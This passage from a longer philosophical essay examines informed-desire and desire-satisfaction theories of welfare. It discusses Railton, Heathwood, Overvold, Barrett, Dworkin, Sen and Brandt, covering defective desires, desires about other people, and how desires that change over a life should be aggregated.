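Some information also changes what a person is able to enjoy. James Griffin writes in *Well-Being* (1986) that he would want many different things if he fully appreciated them, but that getting them now might do nothing for him. "You would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he writes, unless it were part of some plan to train his palate. Yet if he would want caviar when fully informed, the theory seems to imply that giving it to him now benefits him, even though he doesn't like it.

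Harsanyi replied that Griffin had described the informed preference wrongly. An informed person would want to eat caviar with a trained palate but not with an untrained one. Caviar then benefits Griffin only after he has trained his palate, which is the right result. The reply works, but the informed person must now also judge what a food is worth to someone whose tastes he may no longer share.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, builds this change of viewpoint into the definition of a person's good. He imagines giving a person complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and flawless reasoning about means and ends. We then ask this ideal adviser what he would want his ordinary self to want if he were in that self's actual position. Asking what the adviser wants for himself would not help. He does not want more information, for instance, because he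 already has all of it, but he may well want his ordinary self to look for some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a tall glass of milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would know this, as well as how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids and what will happen if he doesn't drink them. He would therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear liquids, and he soon recovers while Lonnie remains listless. Railton thinks that the match between Tad's wants and his interests helps to explain why Tad fares better. This supports the idea that a person's interests are facts about that person and not just a philosopher's device.

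But an adviser who knows everything about a person may not want what is good for that person. Heathwood points out that an ideal adviser might find the ordinary self's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish that self ill. The adviser might also care more about other people and want the ordinary self to make sacrifices for them, which is part of the problem of desires about other people. If we stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the ordinary self, then, as Heathwood says, the account becomes circular. It defines what is good for a person as whatever someone who wants what is good for that person would want.

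Shemmer (2011) raises a different difficulty in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. An informed self can't want the ordinary self to have a desire that would be irrational for the ordinary self. So what the informed self can reasonably recommend depends on what information it could reliably pass on. If Lonnie has no idea that he is dehydrated, he may have no good reason to want water more than milk. This is awkward for Railton's definition, but it need not trouble a utilitarian planner much. To decide what Lonnie should get, the planner can ask what his informed self would want him to be given, whether or not Lonnie could come to want it.

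### Whether the correction already assumes an idea of welfare

Thomas Schwartz suspected that the circularity goes well beyond the benevolent adviser. In another essay in Miller and Williams, he listed several ways preferences can be defective. Some rest on false or incomplete information, and some conflict with sensible rules for pursuing one's own aims. Others are poorly cultivated, as when people don't enjoy great music because they never learned to hear what is in it. Still others result from bad conditioning, such as advertising that makes people relish unwholesome food.

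Schwartz argued that any theory of welfare can be stated as a corrected-preference theory. Someone who thinks welfare is just physical fitness can say that it consists in getting what one would want if one's preferences had no defects, and then classify every preference for something other than fitness as a defect. Preferences would then play no part in determining what welfare is. To avoid this, we need a list of defects that doesn't depend on a prior view of what is good for people. Schwartz doubted that anyone could describe poor cultivation or bad conditioning without relying on such a view. For example, parents and advertisers both shape what children like to eat. To say that the parents educated a child's tastes and the advertisers distorted them, we seem to need to know already which tastes are better for the child.

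The charge has less force against a correction that only supplies facts. We can describe a man's ignorance of his allergy without saying anything about what is good for him, and Brandt excluded evaluative language from his therapy to keep values out of it. But besides correcting factual errors, Harsanyi refused to count what he called spurious preferences, such as those of people who wash their hands repeatedly because of a neurosis, or who have convinced themselves that they like something fashionable. To tell a compulsion from an unusual taste, he relied partly on how incomprehensible and pointless the behaviour looks. He applied this test to Rawls's imaginary man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, and concluded that the man must be disturbed.

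That is a guess about the man's psychology and could be false. If he counts grass calmly, knows what else he could be doing and has no wish to stop, the only remaining objection is that grass-counting is pointless. Harsanyi ruled out this kind of objection when he discussed Peter's choice of history over mathematics. Schwartz's charge therefore leaves the theorist with two unwelcome options. A correction that uses only facts may leave the alcoholic's craving and the grass counter's ambition in place. One strong enough to remove them will probably draw on an idea of welfare that doesn't come from desire.

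### Counting desires as they are

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that desire theorists don't need a correction, because something can be good for a person in itself but bad for them once we count its effects. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Up to the point where he would fall ill, his life goes better if he drinks, because he gets something he very much wants. Over a longer period it goes worse, because the illness frustrates many of his later desires.

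The formula for total desire satisfaction gives this result without using the hypothetical desires of an informed self. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and his later desires to feel well, go to work and see his friends have a total strength of 20. His balance is 5 − 20 = −15 if he drinks and 20 − 5 = 15 if he doesn't. The theorist can therefore say that his desire to drink was a bad one to satisfy, while counting every desire he actually has in each course of events.

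This account also covers cases in which information would make no difference. A woman who puts off going to the dentist may know exactly what will happen to her teeth, but the desires that her toothache will frustrate still count against staying at home. Heathwood (2006), *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, calls ideal desires "the deus ex machina of the desire satisfaction literature", because philosophers bring them in to deal with every objection. Heathwood adds that they may not even work, since people can keep irrational desires even when they know all the facts.

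Heathwood treats uncultivated tastes in a similar way. If one twin likes Muzak and mashed potatoes and the other likes Mozart and fine cooking, the first may get bored sooner, or may never want his pleasures as intensely as the second wants his. Either would make his life go worse without making the satisfaction of a desire for Muzak worth any less. If neither is true, and the twins want and enjoy their music equally, Heathwood sees no reason to say that the first is worse off. He says much the same about the grass counter, whose life may lack excellence or achievement without being low in welfare. Heathwood's separation of welfare from these other values is convincing here, because we could pity the grass counter for what he misses and still think that stopping him from counting would harm him.

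His treatment of the twins is harder to fit into the utilitarian construction. Schwartz had considered a similar reply and asked how anyone could tell that one set of preferences has a greater capacity for satisfaction than another. If a man could grow up with either twin's tastes, we need a common unit to compare the two people he might become, and we can't get one from his choices between gambles. The problem of comparing different people therefore arises here within a single life.

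Two kinds of bad desire also remain a problem. People who have learned to want very little may never suffer the later frustrations on which Heathwood relies, which is one reason adaptive preferences need a separate discussion. And someone may feel driven to do something that holds no appeal for him, like Harsanyi's compulsive hand-washer. For the second kind, Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, counts only desires that involve genuine attraction to their object, not a mere disposition to try to get it. This excludes the hand-washer's desire without anyone having to judge whether washing is worthwhile, but it doesn't exclude the alcoholic's desire for drink if drink still attracts him.

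### The strength of a hypothetical desire

A theorist who corrects desires gives up much of what the last stage of the construction achieved. Harsanyi acknowledged that informed preferences, unlike actual ones, are "theoretical constructs" that nobody can observe directly. He suggested that we could infer them in part from the person's actual preferences. If an option has important advantages by a person's own standards and no significant drawbacks, but he doesn't know this, we can safely assume that he would prefer it if he did. We can also look at what well-informed people want. If most of them highly value something, such as friendship, a person who shows no interest in it would probably value it about as much if he knew more, unless something prevents him from benefiting, such as a special difficulty in making friends.

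The inference from the person's own preferences is sound enough for Ron, but it shows only which option he would prefer, not by how much. The inference from other people does show how strong the preference would be, but only if the person resembles them. In one of Harsanyi's own examples, most patients dying in severe pain would choose strong painkillers, but Freud refused them because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment. Freud knew what he was refusing, so an observer who estimated his informed preference from other patients would have wrongly concluded that he preferred the painkillers.

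We also cannot offer gambles to a fully informed self, as we could to the woman who valued a book against a concert ticket. We could try to inform her first, but Railton warns that the information may alter the interests we are trying to measure. He suggests that we might instead proceed in small steps. We can often predict how someone's wants would change if that person learned one more fact, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a long enough series of such predictions might tell us what the person would want with full information. Railton admits that this works only if the order in which the person learns the facts does not affect the result. The experiments on preference reversal suggest that it might, since even the form of a question can change the answer.

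The result also depends on who makes the correction. An observer can only ask what a person would want if that person's beliefs agreed with the observer's best information, so two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will attribute different informed preferences to Ron. Economists who try to recover corrected preferences from data on choices similarly have to decide which choices were mistakes. A theorist who counts actual desires has a smaller problem of the same kind. To know that the man should not drink from the river, we have to estimate how strong his desires would be if he became sick, which may never happen. The problem is smaller because we have plenty of experience of the ordinary desires of sick people.

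Errors in these estimates can change who should get what. In the example of the brownie and the ice cream, Ann preferred the brownie by 7 and Ben by only 1. Suppose Ben has never eaten a brownie, and similar people who have eaten one desire it with a strength of anywhere from 5 to 13. His desire for the ice cream has a strength of 4, so his informed preference for the brownie could be anywhere from 1 to 9. Ann should get the brownie if it is below 7 and Ben should if it is above, but Ben can't tell us which it is because he doesn't know what brownies taste like.

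## Desires about other people

A planner who knew the strength of everyone's informed desires would still have to decide whose welfare each desire affects. The formula for the social total assumes that satisfying a desire benefits the person who has it. This is easy to accept for Ben's desire for a brownie, because Ben would get to eat it, but harder when the desire is about somebody else.

Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You talk to a stranger on a train, learn that they are ill, and come to want them to recover. They do recover, but you never meet again or hear about it. Your desire has been fulfilled, so the plain desire theory implies that your life has gone better. Few philosophers believe this. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) treats the example as one case of the general problem that people want many things that seem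 to have nothing to do with their own welfare.

The difficulty remains even if you hear the news. Barrett supposes that you keep the desire for years and learn of the stranger's recovery when it happens. The news may please you, but the recovery itself still doesn't seem to make you better off. Correcting your factual errors doesn't remove the difficulty, since a well-informed person would still want the stranger to get well. A theorist also can't say that you only wanted the pleasure of good news, just as the giver in Harsanyi's example of the present wasn't really after their own pleasure.

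### Whether anyone can sacrifice their own welfare

The philosopher Mark Overvold argued that if all of a person's desires count towards that person's welfare, self-sacrifice becomes impossible. In his essay in Miller and Williams, he criticizes Brandt's earlier definition of the best act for a person as the one they would most want to do if they were fully informed and their desires were rational. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, and the person has to foresee the harm, or else the act is the result of coercion or a mistake. But someone who acts voluntarily, knowing all the consequences, does what they most want to do, all things considered. On Brandt's definition, that act is best for them, so it isn't a sacrifice.

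Schwartz describes a case of this kind in the same volume, in which he and his daughter both badly need medical treatment and he can afford it for only one of them. He knows all the relevant facts and prefers that she get the treatment. The desire theory then implies that her treatment is better for him than his own would be, which he calls preposterous. He thinks the theory amounts to a form of psychological egoism, the doctrine that people ultimately seek only their own good, and makes that doctrine true by definition.

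Counting the later desires that an act will frustrate, as Heathwood did with the polluted river, partly answers this argument. Suppose the father's desire for his daughter's recovery has a strength of 20, and his present and future desires for his own health and everything that depends on it have a total strength of 45. His balance is 20 − 45 = −25 if he gives her the treatment and 45 − 20 = 25 if he keeps it, so giving it to her is a sacrifice. But if his desire for her recovery has a strength of 60, his balance is 15 if he gives her the treatment and −15 if he keeps it. A sufficiently devoted father would then gain by going untreated, which is hard to believe, since he loses his health just as an indifferent father would.

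### Overvold's test

Overvold concluded that only some desires bear on a person's welfare. He proposed that a desire counts only if it is logically impossible for the desired outcome to obtain at a given time unless the person exists at that time. I can't be free of pain or know Greek tomorrow unless I exist tomorrow, so my desires for these things count.

The test gives the right answer for the stranger on the train, who could recover even if you had died in the meantime. It also allows people to benefit from unselfish acts, as Overvold wanted. A woman who helps the stranger might feel great satisfaction afterwards. She must exist to feel it, so if she wants such feelings, having them can improve her life, even if they had nothing to do with why she helped.

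The test does less well with the woman who wants her friend in India to have received her letter. The letter could arrive after the woman's death, so satisfying her desire doesn't logically require her to exist at that time, and the desire doesn't count. Anyone who adopts the test must say that the letter's arrival does her no good in itself, however much she wanted it, though hearing about it might.

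Whether a desire passes the test can also depend on how it is worded. A man's wish that his wife be happy fails, because she could be happy after his death. But his wish that his *present* wife be happy passes, because he has to be alive for her to be his wife rather than his widow. Adding "and I live in a world where this happens" would let almost any desire pass in the same way. Overvold therefore added that the person must want the outcome because of their own part in it. To apply this condition, we imagine that the man is fully informed and has lost every desire for outcomes that don't require his existence. If he no longer cares whether his present wife is happy, the original wish was about her and doesn't count.

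This repair stops the rewording, but it doesn't exclude the desire to do one's duty. Barrett reports a counterexample from Velleman, a person who wants above all to do their duty. This desire passes the repaired test because nobody can do their duty without existing, and such a person may care very much that they themselves do it, not just that somebody does. If duty requires them to ruin their health, the test implies that they benefit from doing so, which is the result Overvold set out to avoid.

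Schwartz thought that other restrictions would fail too. If we count only self-interested preferences, we define welfare in terms of interests, which is circular or nearly so. If we exclude only ethical preferences, we still count the preferences of a Mafia godfather who happily makes sacrifices so that his son can prosper in crime. If we exclude every preference that mentions other people, we exclude too much, because marrying or seeing a doctor can be good for a person.

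### Wanting something for someone's sake

Barrett's solution is to count a desire towards a person's welfare when they want the thing for their own sake. He argues that a full description of a desire has to include who has it, what it is for, how strong it is, and for whose sake the person has it. A daughter who is up for an award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake rather than hers. Both desires would be his, both would be for the same outcome, and they could be equally strong, so the difference must be for whose sake he wants her to win.

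Barrett objects to explaining the difference by saying that the father wants the award only as a means, either to his own pride or to her joy. People can want something for different people's sakes, Barrett argues, even when they don't want it as a means. If a friend's child is in danger, you might want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for the parent's, or for nobody's in particular.

On this account, you want the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit you. A person who ruins their health out of duty usually acts for other people's sake, or for nobody's, and so makes a real sacrifice. The account also allows for the common view that parents are better off when their children do well. A parent might say, "I want you to be okay selfishly; please wear a helmet for me." This parent wants the child to be safe both for the child's sake and for their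 own, and only the second desire counts towards the parent's welfare.

A natural objection is that wanting something for my own sake just means wanting it because it is good for me, so the account uses the idea of welfare to explain welfare. Barrett replies that we can want something for a person's sake without wanting it because it is good for them. A mother may admit that her dissolute son has a very high level of welfare and still want him to become a better person, for his sake, even if it makes him worse off. This is a good reply, although the example won't persuade someone who doubts that a life of villainy can go well for the villain.

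For a utilitarian, the greater problem is measurement. Suppose the father's choices between gambles show that he values his daughter's award at 0.6 on his von Neumann-Morgenstern scale. He would make the same choices whether he wanted it entirely for her sake, entirely for his own, or half for each, but the amount that counts towards his welfare would be 0, 0.6 or 0.3 respectively. Barrett treats the strength of a desire and the person for whose sake one has it as basic psychological facts, so his theory doesn't require behaviour to reveal them. But a planner still has to find some evidence of them, and may have to rely on the father's own account of his motives, which is likely to be flattering.

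### How popular people get more

Desires about other people also affect which outcome has the higher total. Suppose there is one place left on a pottery course, and Dan wants it with a strength of 8 and Carla with a strength of 5. W is 8 − 5 = 3 if Dan gets it and 5 − 8 = −3 if Carla does. Now suppose four of Carla's friends, who have no interest in pottery, each have a desire of strength 1 that she get the place. W is then 8 − 5 − 4 = −1 if Dan gets it and 5 + 4 − 8 = 1 if Carla does. Carla gets the place, although Dan wants it more, because her friends' desires are counted too.

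The effect compounds when people care about each other's overall satisfaction. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which two partners' desires about their own lives are satisfied, and suppose each cares about the other's total half as much as about their own life:

**Uₐ = a + ½U_b and U_b = b + ½Uₐ**

Adding the two equations gives Uₐ + U_b = 2(a + b). Everything that happens to the couple therefore counts twice as much in the social total as it would if it happened to two people who cared only about themselves. If each gave the other's total a weight of 0.9, it would count ten times as much.

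The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this kind of double counting a central objection to utilitarianism. In a 1976 article in The New York Review of Books about racial preferences in law school admissions, he distinguished personal from external preferences. Personal preferences are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, while external preferences are for their assignment to other people. Suppose a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre. If people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from their own preference and from somebody else's. If people oppose the theatre because they think plays are immoral, theatregoers lose out because of other people's disapproval.

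Dworkin's most serious example concerns scarce medicine. Many citizens who are not ill are racists, and want the medicine to go to a white patient rather than a black patient who needs it more. Since the strengths of desires add up, enough people with a mild prejudice can outweigh any need. Dworkin thought utilitarianism owed much of its popularity to seeming to treat people equally, as in Bentham's phrase "each to count for one and none for more than one". When external preferences count, a person's chances depend partly on how much others respect or like them, and that equality is lost. He concluded that utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

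H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice in such cases. Carla's friends have preferences of their own, and ignoring these would fail to treat the friends as equals. Dworkin answered that this would be true of votes, because a friend who gives Carla a vote has none left for themselves. With preferences, the friends' desires about their own lives still count at full strength, and their wishes for Carla are added to them. I think Hart is right that "double counting" is a misleading name, but Dworkin's complaint doesn't depend on it. Dan still loses the place because he has fewer friends, regardless of how much either of them wants to do pottery.

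The two kinds of preference are harder to separate in practice. Dworkin describes a white law student who prefers to have only white classmates. This preference is about the student's own life, but people often have such preferences only because they have contempt for black people. Where prejudice is common, Dworkin thought, we could not use surveys or markets to find out what people would want without it. He concluded that in such a community no utilitarian argument for putting the minority at a disadvantage could be fair.

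### Malice and the source of the exclusion

Harsanyi also excluded some desires from the social total, including ones that a person would keep after full information and careful thought. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he excluded "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of spite. He still counted a malicious person as a member of the moral community, excluding only the hostile part of their personality.

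In his later paper on substantive goods, Harsanyi went further and held that the social total must exclude all external preferences, even if some of them still count toward an individual's own utility. The appeal to goodwill doesn't support this wider exclusion, because people who wish Carla well have goodwill. Harsanyi needs something like Dworkin's argument from equality to support it. The exclusion also means that the social total is no longer the sum of people's full utilities. A father's utility may rise when his daughter recovers, but the planner counts only the daughter's desire to get well and the father's desires for himself.

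Many critics think a desire utilitarian isn't entitled to these exclusions. *Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (1994) notes that if utility is the satisfaction of actual desires, satisfying any desire increases it, however vile the desire. A sadist's desire is as real as anyone else's, and it may be stronger. Excluding it seems to require a moral standard that doesn't come from desire. Harsanyi partly admitted this. He mentioned the philosopher Leonard Nelson's view that we must respect only people's legitimate interests, and conceded that Nelson had given no clear criterion of legitimacy. Harsanyi wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

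One response is to exclude no desires. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the opposing view, thought that a sadist's enjoyment is not bad in itself and that we object to it because sadism causes suffering. On a desire theory, this means counting the sadist's desire and expecting the victim's desires to outweigh it. They usually will if there is one sadist and one victim. But if ten thousand spectators each want, with a strength of 1, to see a prisoner tortured, their combined desires will outweigh the prisoner's desire to avoid it unless that desire has a strength of more than 10,000.

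Barrett's account would exclude some external preferences without appealing to a moral standard. If Carla's friends want her to have the place for her sake, her getting it adds nothing to their welfare, so there is no reason to include their wish in a sum of welfare. The same goes for a racist who, for the sake of some imagined racial order, opposes treating a black patient. But malice is often selfish. An envious man may, for his own sake, strongly want his rival to fail, and on Barrett's account the rival's failure then makes the envious man better off.

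The better reply is to accept that the exclusion rests on a moral standard, but one that utilitarians already hold. The sum depends on a principle of equality, that equally strong desires should have equal weight whoever has them, and nobody's desires imply this principle. Dworkin used the same principle to decide which desires go into the sum. His rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a desire is noble, since it leaves out kind and cruel wishes alike. He later argued that utilitarians who count a Nazi's wish that Jews get less are contradicting themselves, because they must hold that the Nazi's view of justice is false. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If the Nazi's wish prevailed, it would do so only because it satisfied the most preferences overall, which is not the justification the Nazi believes in. This seems correct,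 but Dworkin's case for the exclusion doesn't depend on a contradiction. People who support the sum because it treats everyone as equals have the same reason to leave the Nazi's wish out.

A utilitarian who gives this reply can no longer claim to count people's desires without judging them. People will also disagree about which desires to exclude. A man who wants to be the richest person in his street has a desire about his own position, but his neighbours can satisfy it by becoming poorer. It is hard to say whether to count this desire as ambition or exclude it as envy.

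### Sen's liberal paradox

Leaving out external preferences has another drawback, which Amartya Sen's work on individual liberty helps to show. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) started from the idea that society should leave some matters to the individual, such as whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority has a preference about them. He proved that even a very weak guarantee of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle, the principle that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better for society.

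His best-known example involves a prudish man, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he would consider a waste.

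If we leave the prude's own reading to him, nobody reading the book is better than the prude reading it. If we leave the lewd man's reading to him, the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so by the Pareto principle the first is better. Each outcome is therefore worse than one of the others, so none is best.

A utilitarian avoids the circle by adding up strengths. Suppose we give nobody reading the book a value of 0 for both men and separate what each wants for himself from what he wants for the other:

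| | Prude's desires | Lewd man's desires | Total, all desires | Total, personal desires only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | −4 (personal) | +10 (external) | 6 | −4 |
| Lewd man reads it | −10 (external) | +7 (personal) | −3 | 7 |
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every desire counts, the planner makes the prude read the book, mainly because the lewd man would enjoy the thought of it. If only personal desires count, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, which is what would happen if each decided for himself. By leaving out external preferences, the planner protects each man's liberty, but both men would prefer that the prude read the book instead.

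This is a particular problem for Harsanyi, whose argument for adding preferences relies on a version of the Pareto principle. He can say that the principle applies only to preferences that remain after the exclusion, but it then loses the simple appeal of giving people what they all want.

Several ways out of the paradox have been popular among economists and philosophers. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* describes the paradox as a clash between freedom, the Pareto principle, and the requirement that a rule work whatever people happen to prefer. One way out is to drop the last requirement and assume that people don't have such meddlesome preferences, but a planner has to work with the preferences people actually have. Another is to let the two men make a bargain, in which the prude reads the book and the lewd man agrees not to. This respects their liberty if they really do agree,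 but someone would have to check that each kept his side. It also doesn't give the planner authority to impose the exchange just because both men would prefer it. Allowing that people may understand the options differently, as Schick stressed in his lottery example, doesn't help either. According to Mapping Ignorance, Hun Chung has proved that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even then.

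### Goods that people can only have together

Dworkin and Barrett both try to assign each desire to the right individual. In his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", the philosopher Charles Taylor doubted that everything people value can be divided among individuals. An article on the essay, *Irreducibly Social Goods as a Presupposition for the Defense of Collective Rights*, explains that he contrasted irreducibly social goods with convergent goods, which we can break down into benefits to individuals. A dam that protects a valley from floods is a convergent good. The villagers have to build it together, but each of them keeps a dry house, and we can add up those benefits. An irreducibly social good is one that a group shares or whose meaning depends on a common background.

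Conversation between equals is a plausible example. When two people talk frankly as equals, each knows that the other sees the conversation that way, and this mutual understanding is part of what they value. Such conversation also depends on a culture in which people recognise frankness and don't mistake it for insolence. Rothfork, paraphrasing Taylor in a set of study notes, says that utilitarians who treat values as belonging to individuals rely on this culture without acknowledging it. They treat a person's enjoyment of frank conversation as a subjective preference, although the person could not have that preference without the culture.

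An individualist can accept nearly all of this. The fact that a good requires a group doesn't show that the group is what benefits. Harsanyi similarly thought friendship valuable to human beings only because they want it. Solitary creatures who had no desire for company and couldn't enjoy it would get nothing from friendship except practical help. On this view, each friend wants to be part of the friendship, both desires count, and the pair gets no further benefit as a pair. Counting both desires isn't the double counting Dworkin complained of, because each friend wants something for their own life.

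Taylor could answer that the culture itself has value, beyond the conversations it makes possible. The individualist should then ask who would be worse off without it. If a language dies out and everyone who might have spoken it is equally content with another, it is hard to name anyone who has lost anything, though we may still feel that the world has lost something. A desire utilitarian must either treat that feeling as one more preference about the world or accept that some things matter apart from anyone's welfare.

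The individualist's answer is weakest where people want a culture to outlast them. Many French speakers in Quebec want their great-grandchildren's generation to speak French. They can't take part in that generation's conversations, so the desire fails Overvold's test. It is also at least partly external in Dworkin's sense, because it concerns how other people will live. A planner who excludes external preferences in order to protect minorities from prejudice will therefore also exclude much of what a minority wants for its own language.

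## Brandt's objection: desires change during a life

A planner who has decided which desires count towards a person's welfare still has to combine them into a figure for that person's whole life. Few people want the same things at 8, 20 and 70, but the formula for the social total has no rule about when a person must have a desire for it to count.

Richard Brandt thought this gap was fatal to the desire theory. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, he supposed that his son, at six, had decided to celebrate turning fifty with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly anyone planning for the boy's lifelong welfare would feel bound to arrange it. Yet if welfare consists in satisfying the desires he has at any time in his life, this one seems to count. Brandt called that conception of welfare "unintelligible". *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey 2011) quotes the passage and tries to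 answer it. Heathwood describes Brandt as a defender of the desire theory in 1979 who had turned against it by 1982, but this passage comes from the 1979 book. The defence that Brandt later acknowledged was a 1966 essay.

### A present for a twentieth birthday

*Two Concepts of Utility* develops Brandt's objection through a choice between two presents. A father wants to do as much as he can for his son, who turns 20 next week. The son has recently become keen on Greek and says he would like a lexicon. For about the same money, the father could buy him a ten-speed bicycle. Brandt assumes the father knows every intrinsic desire his son will have at every moment of his life, how strong each is on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, and what each present would lead to. A lack of information therefore can't be the reason if the desire theory still fails to determine which present is better.

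From age 6 to 18, the son's desire for a bicycle has a strength of 10 and his desire for a lexicon has a strength of 0. From 19 until some time after 20, the bicycle is at 5 and the lexicon at 15. After that the lexicon falls to 1 and the bicycle stays at 5. Brandt didn't say when the enthusiasm for Greek ends or how long the son lives, so he couldn't calculate totals. Suppose that the enthusiasm ends at 21 and the son dies at 80, and that we count one figure for each year. If we add up his desires from age 6, we get:

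**Bicycle: (13 × 10) + (61 × 5) = 435**

**Lexicon: (13 × 0) + (2 × 15) + (59 × 1) = 89**

If we add up only his desires from 20 onwards, we get:

**Bicycle: 60 × 5 = 300**

**Lexicon: (1 × 15) + (59 × 1) = 74**

But if we count only what he wants when his father decides, or on the birthday itself, he wants the lexicon more, by 15 to 5. Even though the father knows exactly how strong each desire is, he can't choose a present until he knows which dates to count.

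The sums also favour the bicycle more heavily than most people would expect. Suppose the son goes on studying Greek happily until he is 30. The sum from age 20 is then 150 + 50 = 200 for the lexicon, compared with 300 for the bicycle. If his enthusiasm lasts *n* years past 20, the lexicon wins only when 15*n* + (60 − *n*) > 300, so *n* must be more than about 17. He would have to love Greek until he was about 37 for the lexicon to outweigh a mild but lifelong liking for bicycles.

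### A common unit for one person at different times

Adding across dates also requires a common unit for the son at different ages. We can't get one from his choices between gambles, because the unit of a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale is arbitrary. If we multiplied both of his numbers at age 20 by 30, making the bicycle 150 and the lexicon 450, he would make all the same choices that year. But the lexicon would now have the higher total from age 20 on, with 450 + 59 = 509 against 150 + 295 = 445 for the bicycle.

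The father may have better evidence for setting this unit than if he were comparing strangers. At 50, the son can remember how he felt about Greek at 20 and compare that with how he feels about something now. But memories fade, and people may recall a lost enthusiasm as sillier or weaker than it was.

Brandt grants that desires at different times can be measured in a common unit, and asks which of them the desire theorist should add up. He was wise to grant this, because his own happiness theory has to add up happiness at different times and so needs a common unit too.

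### Whether past desires count

Brandt first considers summing desires over the whole life, including the past. This fits our view that the lexicon was a better present if the son is glad of it for five years rather than a day. But Brandt finds the procedure artificial. It makes a present more valuable the longer someone wanted it beforehand, even if he hardly ever thought of it and never felt its absence. It also counts in the present's favor every later year in which he would be glad of it if he thought about it, even though he never does.

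The procedure also puts no limit on when the desired event can happen, so we could add to the welfare of people long dead by doing what they wanted. Brandt did not want to maximise utility in that sense. He accepted that courts should often follow a dead person's will, but for the sake of the living, who benefit from being able to control what happens to their property after they die.

A simpler procedure is to ignore desires from before the decision, or from before the event itself. Brandt notes that what a person didn't want at 8 is irrelevant to what we should give him at 20. Someone choosing for himself would find it odd to consult what he wanted ten years ago, except as a clue to what he wants now or will want later. The same reasons support ignoring desires that end between the decision and the event. That interval is only a week for the birthday present but may be decades for someone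 writing a will.

Brandt objects that the desire theory doesn't explain why we should ignore past desires. On the happiness theory, we can ignore the past because nothing we do now can change how happy someone was last year. But a desire is satisfied when the desired event occurs, whether or not the person knows, so we can still satisfy a desire someone had last year about what would happen today.

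Past desires sometimes seem to matter too. In an example Brandt took from Derek Parfit and James Griffin, a convinced sceptic has rebelled against a religious upbringing. For most of his life he wants nobody to call a priest when he is dying, and he fears that he will weaken at the end. He does weaken, and asks for a priest. If we ignore his past desires, we will send for one, and Brandt expects that some people will be uncomfortable about this. The theorist could say that the dying man's desire isn't an informed one, but that needs an argument, because he may know every relevant fact and simply be afraid.

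### Whether later desires count

If we ignored future desires as well, we would not need to add up desires over time. The father would then consider only what his son wants at the time of the decision, or only what his son wants at the time of the event.

The time of the event isn't always a single moment. The son wants to own the lexicon and look up words in it for years, so Brandt suggests averaging the strength of the desire over the whole period of ownership. If the son keeps either present until he dies, the averages are 5 for the bicycle and 74 ÷ 60, or about 1.2, for the lexicon. A father who counts desires at the time of the event therefore buys the lexicon if he takes the event to be the birthday, but the bicycle if he takes it to be the period of ownership.

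| Desires the father counts | Bicycle | Lexicon | Better present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them from age 6 | 435 | 89 | Bicycle |
| All of them from age 20 | 300 | 74 | Bicycle |
| Those at the decision or on the birthday | 5 | 15 | Lexicon |
| The average while he owns the present | 5 | 1.2 | Bicycle |
| Those just before death | 5 | 1 | Bicycle |

Brandt turns to the example of an expensive wedding because a wedding is over quickly. A couple badly want one, both when they plan it and on the day, but for years afterwards they strongly wish they had spent the money on things that last. If only their desires at the time count, the wedding was the right choice and their later regret is irrelevant. Brandt says some philosophers would certainly refuse to ignore that regret.

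Giving all the weight to the end of life would be no better. Suppose we give a person something he likes very much and is glad of for decades. Near death, he wishes intensely that he had done without it and lived a spartan life of intellectual achievement. Brandt doesn't believe we made a mistake in giving it to him, and it is hard to disagree. A dying person has the advantage of looking back on his whole life, but he may judge his thirties no more accurately than a young man would judge his own old age.

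### Why happiness looks easier to add

On Brandt's happiness theory, the father works out how much happier his son would be with one present than with the other at each future moment. He plots the difference on a graph, above zero when the bicycle is better and below zero when the lexicon is, and compares the two areas. If the bicycle would make the son happier by 2 units during 1,000 hours of riding, and the lexicon would make him happier by 4 units during 300 hours of reading, the areas are 2,000 and 1,200, and the son should get the bicycle. To find the total for society, we add everyone's results.

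Wanting plays a part in this theory too, because Brandt explains enjoyment as wanting an experience to continue. But the wanting must occur during the experience. Brandt contrasts this with a proposal by Robert McNaughton, on which one experience is happier than another if the person prefers it, whenever that preference occurs. Brandt objects that people's rankings of experiences change over time. A traveller who was seasick last year may mind the memory much less by the time he thinks of booking another voyage, even though the sickness itself was just as bad.

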